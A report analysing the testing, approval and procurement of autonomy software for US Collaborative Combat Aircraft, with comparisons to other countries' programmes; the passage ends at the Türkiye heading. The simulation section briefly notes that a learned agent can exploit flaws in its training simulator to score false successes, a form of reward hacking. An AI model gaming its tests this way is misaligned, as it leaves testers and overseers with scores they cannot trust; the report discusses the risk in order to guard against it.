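DARPA's ACE programme made 21 flights with the X-62A. Even if all the flights had used identical software and none had failed, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 13% per flight.

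Commercial aviation has a far stricter standard. Regulators want failures that could destroy an aircraft to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this through test flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, so manufacturers must rely heavily on analysing the design.

The formula is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble how the Air Force will use the jet. Sixty attacks on the same simulated target on the same clear afternoon are closer to one trial than to sixty independent ones. Flying more sorties without jamming cannot establish the failure rate under jamming.

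However, the formula leaves out everything else engineers know about the software. If they have read and tested every branch of a behaviour tree, then after 60 clean sorties they can reasonably believe that its failure rate is well below 5%. This argument is much harder to make for a large neural network.

### Simulation and what it rests on

A computer may be able to simulate 3,000 sorties overnight. Engineers validate the simulator so that its results count as evidence. They fly some real sorties, run the same conditions in the simulator, compare the two, correct the simulator, and repeat.

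Before the YFQ-44A fired a missile in July 2026, the U.S. Air Force flew it with inert missiles to measure its handling, then tested the data link between the jet and the weapon. The test team used this work to refine and validate the models it needed for a safe shot.

Even after validation, the safety argument depends on the simulator being right about situations that nobody has flown. Suppose it predicts the wrong outcome in 2% of situations. After a million simulated sorties without a failure, the real failure rate could still be as high as 2%. Testers who compared only outcomes would need about 3,000 real sorties to show that the simulator is wrong less than once in 1,000, and they were using simulation to avoid flying that many.

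Testers can get around this by validating the parts of the simulator separately. A single flight produces thousands of measurements of how fast the jet turned and how far away its radar detected targets. If the parts are accurate and engineers understand how they combine, the simulator can give good predictions of fights nobody has flown. This works well for aerodynamics but much less well for an enemy's newest jammer, which testers may never have measured.

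The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), says the Joint Simulation Environment made adequate tests of the F-35 possible because it could present more threats at once than any open-air range.

DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from March 2026, warned that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated models. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that US intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E also asked for investment in a "credible synthetic range" that can test both the software of autonomous systems and the computers it runs on.

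Testers need to evaluate a learned agent in a different simulator from the one it trained in. The agent can exploit flaws in its training simulator, and the exploit would count as a success in a test there.

### Retesting after an update

After each software update, the Air Force has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. If all six vendors released an update each quarter, it would have 48 approvals to make in a year, four for each of the 12 possible pairings of software and aircraft. Flying 60 sorties for each approval would take 2,880 sorties a year, or about eight a day, and would rule out only failure rates above 5%. The Air Force may never field all 12 pairings. By February 2026 it had integrated only two, according to Defense One.

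Regression testing means repeating old tests on a new version of the software to check whether the changes broke anything. After a small change to hand-written code, engineers can trace which functions depend on the changed lines and concentrate on testing those. Retraining a neural network can change every parameter, so they have to repeat all the tests, which usually means running most of them in simulation.

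An update can improve the total score and still introduce new faults. Suppose the old version failed 15 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and the new one fails 12. If only five of those 12 were on the old list, the update has introduced seven new failures, and one of them might be an attack on a friendly aircraft. Vendors may also tune their software to tests they see every quarter. Growing the hidden test data over time, as the Pentagon's manual calls for, helps prevent this.

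Programmes sometimes knowingly remove abilities in an update. According to DOT&E, the F-35 programme disabled some combat abilities that older aircraft had, to stabilise the jet on new computing hardware called TR-3. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 jets with this hardware, and DOT&E counted none of them as combat-capable.

Partitioned approval reduces the work further, because flight autonomy and the runtime monitor stay approved when mission autonomy changes. Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again after changing the software it supervises. The jet's computers also have to reserve memory and processing time for flight autonomy, so that it keeps running if the mission software crashes.

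In the example, the Air Force would thoroughly test 24 releases a year in simulations of both aircraft. Each of the 48 pairings of release and aircraft would then need only a shorter check on the real computers and in the air. That is still a lot of work, but far less than 48 full test campaigns.

The savings depend on the assumptions behind the original approval still holding. Flight autonomy may be safe as long as commands arrive on time and its figures for fuel and weapons are correct. If new mission software sends commands twice as often, or the jet carries a heavier missile, engineers have to check those assumptions again. An error in the approved part is also more serious, because it affects every vendor's software on that aircraft.

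Partitioning does little to reduce the testing that target identification needs. If an update changes how the software distinguishes between aircraft, testers need new evidence that it does so correctly, even if the jet flies exactly as before.

### Who does the testing

Vendors test their own products and have good reasons to find faults early, but they also want to sell them. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing, at Edwards, handles much of the flight testing. Its team for the YFQ-44A missile test included military personnel, civilian officials and contractors. The Experimental Operations Unit also works "side-by-side" with the wing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Working this closely helps fix problems quickly, but it makes the testers less independent.

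Operational tests are meant to show whether a weapon works in realistic conditions with its intended users. Each service has an agency that plans and runs them, and DOT&E oversees the tests of the programmes on its list. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many methods for testing machine learning don't suit the Pentagon because one organisation builds the software and another tests it. For example, a method that relies on the training data is of little use to a tester who can't get that data.

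The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) praised the Air Force's 75 years of disciplined testing. But the study found that the service lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI anywhere near as rigorously as its other weapons, according to Federal News Network. *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023) reported that the Academies called for immediate and sustained investment in areas including staff, digital infrastructure and testing.

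Besides the 2024 manual, the Pentagon has since issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, both in 2025. These give testers a better idea of what to do, but the Academies had also asked for people and equipment.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office.

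Sources disagree about how large the office was before the cuts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the pre-cut number at 126. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military staff actually worked there. On any of these figures, the office first lost more than half its civilian posts and later recovered some.

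The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation. But staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and Military Times reports particular gaps in electronic warfare. Those gaps matter for CCAs because jamming is one of the main reasons they need autonomy. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify a case of this happening.

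### The case for faster testing

Hegseth has defended the wider push for speed by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In war, slow testing keeps crews flying the old version, faults included, and gives the enemy more time to learn how it behaves. Small, frequent releases are also easier to check than one large release every few years, because engineers have fewer changes to search when something goes wrong.

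The think tank CNAS (2025) wants the Pentagon to broaden its test safety policies because a failure on an aircraft with no pilot aboard poses a different risk to human life. The Air Force has already tried a faster operational testing process with CCAs at Creech, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

This argument weakens once the jet carries live missiles and flies beside an F-22, because other people then bear much of the risk. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to DOT&E "reckless and damaging". DOT&E plans to study where recent staff reductions across the Pentagon's test organisations have left gaps in expertise.

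Programmes can move quickly without cutting the number of testers. In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated short rounds, and using digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a weapon. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. Joining a programme earlier and staying through every round will probably take more of the testers' time, but DOT&E's air warfare group went from 14 civilian posts before the cuts to six in January 2026.

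## How does the US Air Force choose among software vendors?

The Air Force is choosing its mission autonomy software through a contest that began with five companies in 2024 and should produce one main supplier by summer 2027. It also wants the losing companies to stay ready to replace the winner and plans to pay less if users are unhappy with the software, but doing all of this at once will be hard.

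### From five unnamed companies to two

In July 2024 Brigadier General Jason Voorheis, who then ran the Air Force's fighter purchases, told reporters that five companies were writing the autonomy software for Increment 1. The Air Force had picked them from an existing consortium of possible CCA suppliers and awarded the contracts a few months earlier without announcing them. Voorheis would not name the companies because of security concerns (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*). He hoped to keep a "robust" marketplace of autonomy vendors for Increment 2, the other US services and foreign partners.

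By 2025 the Air Force had apparently narrowed the field to two vendors. Citing unnamed sources, Trimble reported in *RTX, Shield AI Win Autonomy Roles For U.S. Air Force CCAs* that Shield AI and RTX, the parent company of Collins Aerospace, would supply the software. According to DefenseScoop, the Air Force first publicly acknowledged the contracts in February 2026. It named Collins as the vendor for the General Atomics jet and Shield AI as the vendor for Anduril's.

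Colonel Helfrich said in the U.S. Air Force announcement that the work on A-GRA proved the service was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". That claim was premature because each jet had one assigned software supplier, and the YFQ-44A didn't fly with Shield AI's software until 24 February, 12 days after the announcement, according to Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026).

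The Air Force has not publicly explained how it narrowed five companies to two, or named the other three. Six companies joined the next contract, so at least one of them was not among the original five.

### The contracts of 17 June 2026

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for the aircraft and separate ones for the software, an approach it calls "software sold separately". Six companies share the software contract.

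| Company | Builds a CCA for Increment 1 | Has a funded first phase | Mission software flown on a CCA by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Yes | Yes | Lattice |
| General Atomics | Yes | No | None reported |
| Lockheed Martin | No | No | None reported |
| Northrop Grumman | No | No | None reported |
| RTX Collins Aerospace | No | Yes | Sidekick |
| Shield AI | No | Yes | Hivemind |

The shared contract lasts six years. During that time the Air Force can buy software licences from any of the six vendors, as long as its products comply with A-GRA. A place in the pool does not guarantee a vendor any sales.

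Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funded options, which pay for the first of two six-month phases. The U.S. Air Force said it chose them for their ability to meet "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements". Each company has six months to bring its software as close as it can to the standard for initial operating capability, when a unit can first use a weapon in operations.

The Air Force will then compare their progress and keep two companies, or even just one, for a second six-month phase, Helfrich said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. A company must reach the operating standard by the end of that phase. The Air Force plans to name a "primary mission autonomy provider" for Increment 1 by summer 2027.

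Six months from 17 June is mid-December 2026, and the Air Force had announced no second-phase award by the start of that month. The Emerald Flag exercise falls in the last weeks of the first phase, so it could give officials new evidence just before they have to decide, though they haven't said whether they will consider it.

All three funded companies had already flown their software on a CCA prototype, as Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* points out. Those flights are sensible evidence of who can meet a tight schedule, but only companies with access to a prototype could make them. Collins and Shield AI had access through their earlier contracts, and Anduril had built one itself. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman had neither form of access.

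The Air Force is treating the aircraft differently from the software. It invited all five original bidders to compete again, kept both General Atomics and Anduril, and will divide orders between them partly by how well they deliver "capability at speed and scale". Because software costs almost nothing to copy, a second software supplier doesn't increase output as a second aircraft manufacturer can. It is useful only if its product is better or competition from it makes the first supplier work harder.

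The winner may also gain business from the Marine Corps, the Navy and US Special Operations Command. All three have agreed with the Air Force on a common baseline that includes autonomy, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). The Air Force is running a separate competition for command-and-control software, which all the vendors can enter.

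### A licence fee that depends on the users

The Air Force said in its announcement that operator feedback and combat performance will help decide what it pays for mission autonomy software, and that a vendor will get the whole licence fee only if its software meets the operators' needs. The announcement did not give the share of the fee at risk or the scoring method.

Suppose a licence costs up to $1 million per aircraft per year. The vendor is guaranteed $600,000, and the other $400,000 is paid in proportion to a score out of 100. A vendor whose software scores 90 earns $960,000 per aircraft, while one whose software scores 50 earns $800,000. For 150 aircraft, the difference is $24 million a year.

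Now suppose a $10 million improvement would raise the vendor's score by 10 points. It would bring in another $40,000 per aircraft each year, or $6 million a year for 150 aircraft, and would pay for itself in under two years. With only 20 aircraft in service, it would bring in $800,000 a year and wouldn't pay for itself within the six-year contract. A fee of this kind therefore gives vendors the least incentive to improve the software when the fleet is small, which is also when the software will probably need the most work. Until summer 2027, the chance of becoming the primary provider should matter much more to the vendors than the fee.

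Operators are good judges of what they see on every flight, such as whether the jets went where they were told, whether the display was clear, and whether the software broke off an attack when they expected it to. They have little chance to judge rare failures. If the software misidentifies an aircraft on one sortie in 1,000, a unit that flies 60 sorties has only about a 6% chance of seeing it happen, so a vendor could earn nearly the full fee for software with a dangerous fault.

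Pilots may also give low marks to tactics that work. Falco won the AlphaDogfight final with head-on attacks that break Air Force training rules, and a pilot flying nearby might reasonably object to them. If vendors start training their software to get high marks, the score becomes a reward function, and the Air Force will have to check whether it measures the right thing.

"Combat performance" is even harder to score, because no CCA has been in combat. The Air Force will have to use exercises and simulations, where the results depend on who designed the opposing force.

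The Air Force hasn't said who will judge the software. The Experimental Operations Unit is the obvious candidate, since its airmen already fly the prototypes and help shape the software as part of their job. The unit works "side-by-side with vendors" from an early stage, according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*. Its members will know the products better than anyone else in uniform, but after helping a company improve its software for a year, they would partly be judging the results of their own advice.

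F-22 pilots from ordinary squadrons would be more independent, and they will have to direct the uncrewed jets. Officials already plan to watch how pilots of crewed aircraft respond to CCAs in exercises, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. The fee would be easier to justify if those pilots supplied the opinions and the 412th Test Wing supplied measurements, such as how often the software identified an aircraft correctly.

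### Does a primary provider end the competition?

Vendor lock is a buyer's dependence on one company because replacing its product would cost too much or is not permitted. The existing supplier can use that cost to raise its price. If a rival's product is equally good, the most the existing supplier can charge before the buyer does better by switching is

$$p_{\max}=p_{\text{rival}}+\frac{S}{N\,T}$$

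where *p* is the licence price per aircraft per year, *S* is the one-off cost of switching, *N* is the number of aircraft and *T* is the number of years the buyer will use the new product.

Suppose a rival charges $800,000 per aircraft per year, switching to it costs $60 million, and the Air Force has 150 aircraft and four years left on the contract. The primary provider can charge up to $900,000 before switching would save money. If A-GRA halves the switching cost, that limit drops to $850,000. With only 20 aircraft and the full $60 million switching cost, the limit rises to $1.55 million, nearly double the rival's price.

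A-GRA mainly reduces the part of *S* that comes from connecting the software to the jet. The Air Force would still have to test the new product and retrain the pilots who direct it. Testing could be the larger cost even if the software installs quickly.

The formula also assumes that a rival exists. A losing company that keeps 50 engineers on its CCA software for three years, at $300,000 each per year, spends $45 million. If it sees a one-in-five chance of replacing the winner, the contract must yield more than $225 million in profit to justify that spending. That equals a year and a half of full licence fees, before costs, for all 150 aircraft in the earlier example. Many companies would move the engineers to other work.

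Some vendors can spread the cost across other customers. Hivemind has run on more than 15 kinds of aircraft and other platforms, according to FlightGlobal, so Shield AI would probably keep developing it even if it lost. But it might stop keeping up with the details of the FQ-42 and FQ-44. The primary provider would learn from every sortie, so its lead could grow each year even if the rivals started out equal.

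The Air Force says it can license software from any of the six companies at any time until 2032. Secretary Meink said the arrangement "keeps the door open" to breakthroughs. It gives the Air Force a legal route to a new supplier without another procurement, which most weapon programmes lack, but it doesn't pay any company to remain a credible alternative.

Still, there are good reasons to choose one provider. With quarterly updates for both aircraft, the Air Force would approve eight combinations a year instead of 48 with six vendors. Pilots would also have only one product to learn.

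As a compromise, the Air Force could pay for a small second licence, perhaps for ten or 20 jets, so that another company keeps getting flight data and feedback. The word "primary" allows this. But Helfrich described the 2027 decision as a single choice, and the Air Force hasn't announced a plan for a secondary provider. Without one, I expect the competition to be real until summer 2027 and fairly weak afterwards.

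### Rivals on the same aircraft

Aircraft makers integrate the mission autonomy, so Anduril has to make Shield AI's software work on the FQ-44 while competing with Shield AI to be the primary provider. General Atomics has no funded option in the current phase, but it is in the pool and could later sell its own software for the FQ-42.

An aircraft maker that also writes autonomy software could gain an advantage over a rival software vendor without sabotaging it. It could answer its own software team's questions in an hour and the rival's in a week, or give the rival a slightly outdated performance model. Its engineers also know from years of work how the jet behaves close to its limits. Outsiders would struggle to tell the effects of any of this from the ordinary delays of a difficult project.

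The aircraft makers also have a strong reason to cooperate. One CCA costs up to about $30 million, as much as 30 years of the hypothetical $1 million annual licence. If the Air Force chooses Hivemind and it flies badly on the FQ-44, Anduril could lose aircraft orders to General Atomics. That risk should prevent obvious failures, but it protects less against software that works acceptably on the jet yet slightly worse than it could.

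The companies are friendly in public, but a software company with a complaint would have little to gain from airing it while it still needs the aircraft maker to help it and the Air Force to choose it. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said it was "excited to collaborate with Collins", Defense One reported. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* reports the argument that the February flight with both Hivemind and Lattice validated the government's open architecture. The flight does show that Anduril was willing to carry a competitor's product.

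US procurement rules require officials to identify and avoid or reduce conflicts of interest like these, for example by separating a company's integration staff from its software staff. The Air Force's June announcement does not describe any such arrangement for CCA. The Air Force relies on A-GRA to make software from any vendor "easily integrated", which helps with the interface but does not ensure that engineers at different companies will cooperate.

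The Air Force could check for unfair treatment by flying each product on both aircraft. If Lattice beat Hivemind on Anduril's jet but lost to it on General Atomics' jet, officials would have reason to ask whether the integration caused the difference. They couldn't tell from a single flight on Anduril's jet whether Lattice did well because it is good software or because Anduril makes both the software and the jet.

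### Who owns the code, the data and the trained models?

The Air Force owns A-GRA but is buying licences for the mission autonomy, which suggests that the vendors will keep ownership of their products. Its June announcement does not mention rights to the source code, the training data or the trained models.

Under the usual US defence contract rules, the government's rights to software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it can generally share the software with anyone. If a company paid, the government can use the software but usually can't give it to a competitor. If both paid, the government can normally share the software, but only for its own purposes. Mission autonomy software probably has mixed funding, since vendors have spent their own money and have also worked on government projects such as ACE.

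An air force may need more than source code to replace a vendor. Another company's engineers could take over a behaviour tree by reading its code, but to take over a neural network they would also need the trained weights, the simulator, the reward function and the list of training opponents. With only the weights, an air force could keep flying the software but would struggle to retrain it when an enemy got a new missile.

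The Air Force must also decide who receives the flight recordings from CCA sorties. If only the primary provider gets them, its lead over the other five will keep growing. Sharing them with all six may give away part of the provider's product, because a competitor could use a year of recordings to train a network to copy Sidekick or Hivemind, much as Dantas and colleagues copied a pilot. The Air Force could share what the sensors detected and how the aircraft performed, but withhold the software's decisions. That would protect the vendor, though competitors would learn less about which tactics worked.

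In 2024 the House Armed Services Committee asked for a briefing on how the Air Force and Navy would write open-systems standards into their requirements for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The issues CRS listed for Congress in November 2025 included the number of aircraft, the risks of relying on autonomy and the difficulty of storing hundreds of drones, but not ownership of the software. The best time to settle ownership is before summer 2027, while several companies are still bidding, because afterwards the winner can charge for anything the contract left out.

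### How other rapid programmes have done

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes but has no separate chapter on CCA. GAO left some programmes out of its detailed assessments because they were classified, though CCA may be absent for another reason. The findings are still a useful guide to what usually goes wrong in weapon programmes.

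Large programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. The Pentagon's faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, is supposed to take no more than five. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and GAO found that some programmes left it without anything troops could use. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that rapid programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

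The CCA programme looks good by that standard. The Air Force has put the still immature mission autonomy in separate contracts from the mature jet engines and airframes. The prototypes first flew within about 18 months of the 2024 awards. The CCA vendors are working at the same time and testing their products together, which differs from the traditional practice GAO criticises of developing hardware and software separately through a fixed sequence of milestones.

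The order of the June decisions is more worrying, because the Air Force chose its production aircraft about a year before it expects to choose the main software for them. If the software is late, the service could own dozens of jets that fly well but can't yet fight, as happened with recent F-35s. Software is easier than a radar to add to a finished aircraft, and crews could train with the jets in the meantime. Still, "initial operating capability" in summer 2027 is a demanding target for products that first flew on a CCA in February 2026.

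Most programmes told GAO that they were using or planning a modular open systems approach, and most said they considered user feedback, so these features set CCA apart less than the Air Force's announcements might suggest. Few programmes had a formal agreement with users about development. The CCA plan is unusual because two vendors' software has already swapped control of a jet in flight, and because users' opinions are supposed to affect the price.

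### The budget and Increment 2

For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs and $150 million for advance procurement, DefenseScoop reported. It also requested $1.4 billion for research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). The total is about $2.5 billion, compared with $804 million the year before, of which $15 million was for procurement.

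CCA is the largest new item in a $30.64 billion request for aircraft, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026), but it makes up about 3% of the total. If the Air Force spent all $996.5 million on jets at $30 million each, it could buy 33. The real number could be higher or lower, because the price is secret and the money may have to cover other things. These figures don't show how much the Air Force expects to spend on software licences.

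The Air Force expected to award production under the fiscal 2027 budget once Congress passed it. On 1 December 2026, two months into that fiscal year, DefenseScoop still described the money as a request.

CCAs also compete with crewed fighters for money, and only crewed aircraft count toward the 1,145 combat-ready fighters the Air Force must have by law. It had 1,098 in May 2026. Both the House bill and the Senate committee's bill for 2027 would keep the requirement limited to crewed aircraft. Under pressure to buy F-35s and F-15EXs, the Air Force may find it easy to cut a second software supplier.

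Increment 2 could give the losing vendors a reason to stay. In July 2024, Helfrich expected to award contracts for it by 2025, and the Air Force planned to work with more than 20 companies, possibly including foreign ones. Two years later, Increment 2 was in a stage called concept refinement. That stage might end by May 2027, and as many as six designs could advance (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

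The Air Force would then choose new aircraft at almost the same time as it names the primary software provider for Increment 1. If it tells the Increment 2 companies to use the winner's software, it will avoid a lot of testing but make the winner much harder to replace. If it holds a new software competition, the other five vendors will have a good reason to wait for Increment 2.

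## How do other services and countries divide the work?

The US Air Force owns the interface, licenses mission autonomy from a pool of vendors and buys the jets under separate contracts. Few other buyers have split the work this finely. Germany obtained the source code of its mission software before choosing an aircraft, while Türkiye gets the jet and the software from one company.

| Buyer and aircraft | Who owns the interface | Who writes the mission autonomy | Can the buyer replace it? | Stated human role |
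|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, carrier-based CCA | US government | Shield AI, in tests on target drones | Yes, by design | Directive 3000.09 applies |
| US Marine Corps, Valkyrie | US government, for the shared baseline | Northrop Grumman | In principle | Directive 3000.09 applies |
| Australia, MQ-28 | Boeing, apparently | Boeing | Boeing says new software is easy to add | A human authorises weapon release |
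| Germany, aircraft undecided | The state owns the mission software | Helsing delivered the first release | Probably, since the state has the code | Rejects lethal weapons beyond human control |
| Sweden, Gripen E (crewed test aircraft) | Saab | Helsing | Untested | The pilot aboard decides whether to fire |
| Türkiye, Kızılelma | Baykar | Baykar | Only with Baykar's help | No detailed public rule |
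| China, GJ-11 and FH-97A | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No detailed public rule |

### The US Navy and Marine Corps

The Navy wants uncrewed jets that can fly from aircraft carriers, and its programme is well behind the Air Force's. In 2025 Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman were working on conceptual designs, while Lockheed Martin worked on a common control system.

A common control system lets the same consoles direct several kinds of drone. That matters on a carrier, which has little room for a separate control station for each type.

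The services also want to pass control of aircraft to each other in flight, so that a Navy pilot could direct an Air Force FQ-44. Their agreement on a common baseline helps, but they will still need compatible radios and encryption keys. The Navy pilot would also have to know how the jet's software tends to behave, which is harder if each service picks a different vendor.

The Marine Corps chose Northrop Grumman and Kratos in January 2026 to develop its first operational CCA from the XQ-58 Valkyrie, a small stealthy jet that first flew in 2019. Kratos makes the airframe, and Northrop supplies the mission equipment and its Prism autonomy software. Northrop leads the team, so no aircraft maker has to integrate a competitor's product. But if the Marines later want different software, they will have to ask Northrop to help replace its own.

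The Valkyrie is also much cheaper than the Air Force's jets. Kratos has estimated that each would cost about $4 million if it built 50 a year, though that figure is several years old and the Marines' equipment will add to it. At that price, the sensors and software could easily cost more than the airframe, which makes the choice of software supplier a larger part of the deal.

### Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat

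Boeing developed the MQ-28 in Australia for the Royal Australian Air Force and writes its mission software. *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reports that the air force is on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028. The MQ-28 lost the first US CCA competition but has since flown in a US-led exercise in the Pacific (Novelly, 2026, *An Australian CCA flew in a Pacific exercise*).

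In December 2025 an MQ-28 destroyed a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120 missile while working with an E-7A radar aircraft and an F/A-18F, according to StratPost's *Rheinmetall, Boeing Offer MQ-28 to Germany*. Boeing says the F/A-18F found and tracked the target, the MQ-28 moved into position, and the E-7A's crew authorised the shot.

The MQ-28 test was more complete than the first missile shots from the American CCAs, which aimed at digital targets. A real missile had to leave the jet, receive good data and hit a physical target. However, a crewed fighter helped with the hardest part by supplying the target's position.

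Boeing announced the MQ-28's first bomb drop on 1 December 2026. The aircraft selected a release point that reduced its exposure to simulated air defences, then dropped a Small Diameter Bomb on a designated ground target after a Boeing operator at a ground station gave permission, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026). Because the operator worked for the manufacturer, the test provides little evidence of how an air force crew would handle the decision.

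Colin Miller, who runs Boeing's Phantom Works division, said the drop showed that such aircraft can adapt "while keeping humans firmly in control". He also said Boeing can "quickly and seamlessly" integrate new mission autonomy. An Australian official would want to know who decides when to integrate it. If Boeing controls the interface, a competitor's software can fly on the MQ-28 only with Boeing's cooperation, however good the engineering is.

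### Germany wants the software before the jet

Germany has no uncrewed fighter in service but could eventually buy hundreds, according to Aviation Week. Breaking Defense's *Drone wingmen face off at Berlin Air Show* (2026) reported that Boeing and its German partner Rheinmetall showed an MQ-28 at the June 2026 event, Helsing showed its CA-1 Europa, Airbus showed a model of its U760 Ravenstorm, and General Atomics showed a version of its CCA.

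The MQ-28 looked like the early favourite because it was already flying and Germany wanted an aircraft by 2029. In October the defence ministry dropped the idea of buying it directly. According to *轉向歐洲自主！德國改「競爭優先」路線 要MQ-28幽靈蝙蝠「入列排隊」* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reports by Politico and Breaking Defense, the ministry had considered buying about 12 MQ-28s as a stopgap while it ran a competition, at an initial cost of more than €800 million. That is at least €67 million per aircraft, although the sum probably covers much more than the jets.

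An internal assessment found that the MQ-28 would need major changes for ground attack and would miss the 2029 date anyway, and that the German-led alternatives were immature. The ministry therefore chose to hold the competition first, with tests from 2027, to give German and European companies more time and to gain more control over sensitive mission software. The MQ-28 can still compete, and Boeing's bomb drop about six weeks later partly resolves the concern about ground attack.

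Germany may now have to wait until the early 2030s. Newdick (2026), in *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, also expects the competition to run into the next decade. If the ministry's assessment is right, the quick purchase wouldn't have met the deadline either, so the delay may not be due to Germany's choice of national control.

Boeing had tried to address the German concern about control. When it partnered with Rheinmetall in March, it promised a digital environment in Germany where German and Australian engineers could test new software. In August the two companies emphasized speed more. Their press release, *Boeing and Rheinmetall German CCA Capability Path* (2026), presented the MQ-28 as a mature aircraft that Germany could use to build up the new capability quickly.

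The German state owns MissionOSBw, the mission software at the core of the country's CFSN project for uncrewed combat aircraft. Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021 to make military AI, gave the German procurement office the first release as source code in November 2026, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026).

With the source code, German engineers can look for faults in the program, compile their own version and, if the contract permits, pay another company to improve it. A-GRA alone doesn't let the US Air Force do this. The engineers will still need Helsing's help if important parts of the software are neural networks and the state doesn't have the training simulator. The state also needs every later release, because last year's code quickly becomes less useful.

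German governments have said that they reject lethal autonomous weapons beyond human control. Germany is also looking for an aircraft that can return home by itself after losing contact with its controllers, according to UNITED24 Media (2026), which relays a report by the German outlet Hartpunkt. The two positions are compatible, because flying home without human control raises few of the concerns that continuing to attack would.

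### Helsing as partner and competitor

Airbus and Helsing agreed in 2024 to cooperate on AI for Wingman, a concept for an uncrewed jet that would accompany crewed fighters. Airbus has ended Wingman and turned to the U760, according to Onalert's *Η Airbus βάζει τέλος στην ανάπτυξη του Wingman* (2026).

By then the two companies were competing for the same German order. Airbus had joined with Kratos to put its own "platform-agnostic" mission system on the XQ-58A, aiming for combat readiness in 2029 (Airbus, 2025). The resulting U740 made its first European flight in October 2026. It took off with a rocket booster, reached Mach 0.8 and accepted new tasks in flight, according to Großwald's *Airbus and Kratos Fly the U740 Valkyrie in Europe* (2026).

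Helsing bought the aircraft maker Grob and is building the CA-1. *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026) describes the CA-1 as an AI-controlled combat jet for attacking ground targets, with a missile warning system from the German company Hensoldt. The jet's first flight is due in early 2027.

Helsing therefore sells an aircraft and delivers the state's mission software. If Germany requires every bidder to use MissionOSBw, Airbus or Boeing will have to integrate a competitor's software, and Helsing will know it better than either of them. If Germany lets each bidder bring its own, MissionOSBw may run on only one of the aircraft. State ownership of the code makes the first option fairer, because the ministry can give all bidders the same release on the same day.

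### Centaur in the Gripen E

Helsing's best public flight evidence comes from a crewed Swedish fighter. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, its AI agent Centaur flew Saab's Gripen E three times in a project funded by Sweden's defence procurement agency. The pilot on board gave control to Centaur, which flew the manoeuvres for a fight beyond visual range and then signalled to the pilot when to fire.

The team began with simulated opponents. On the third flight Centaur faced a real Gripen D, and the testers varied the starting distance, speed and geometry. They also cut off the target data that command and control would normally send, so the Gripen E had to rely on its own sensors.

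The test complements the X-62A dogfights because Centaur had to work with what a radar could supply instead of receiving its opponent's position directly. The test didn't include closing in on another jet, so the X-62A flights remain the better evidence about avoiding collisions.

Saab and Helsing reported success but published no score, such as how often Centaur reached a firing position before the Gripen D did. Three flights are also too few to judge reliability. Even if all three had gone without a failure, they would rule out only failure rates above about 63% per flight, although each flight included several set-ups.

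Saab could add Centaur quickly in part because the Gripen E separates flight-critical software from tactical software. The Air Force wanted the same separation for its CCAs, but Saab designed it into its own jet without a government-owned standard and then let its chosen partner, Helsing, use it. Saab owns a small stake in Helsing, so the two had reason to cooperate. A software company that competed with Saab might have found the same interface harder to use.

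### Türkiye's Kızılelma

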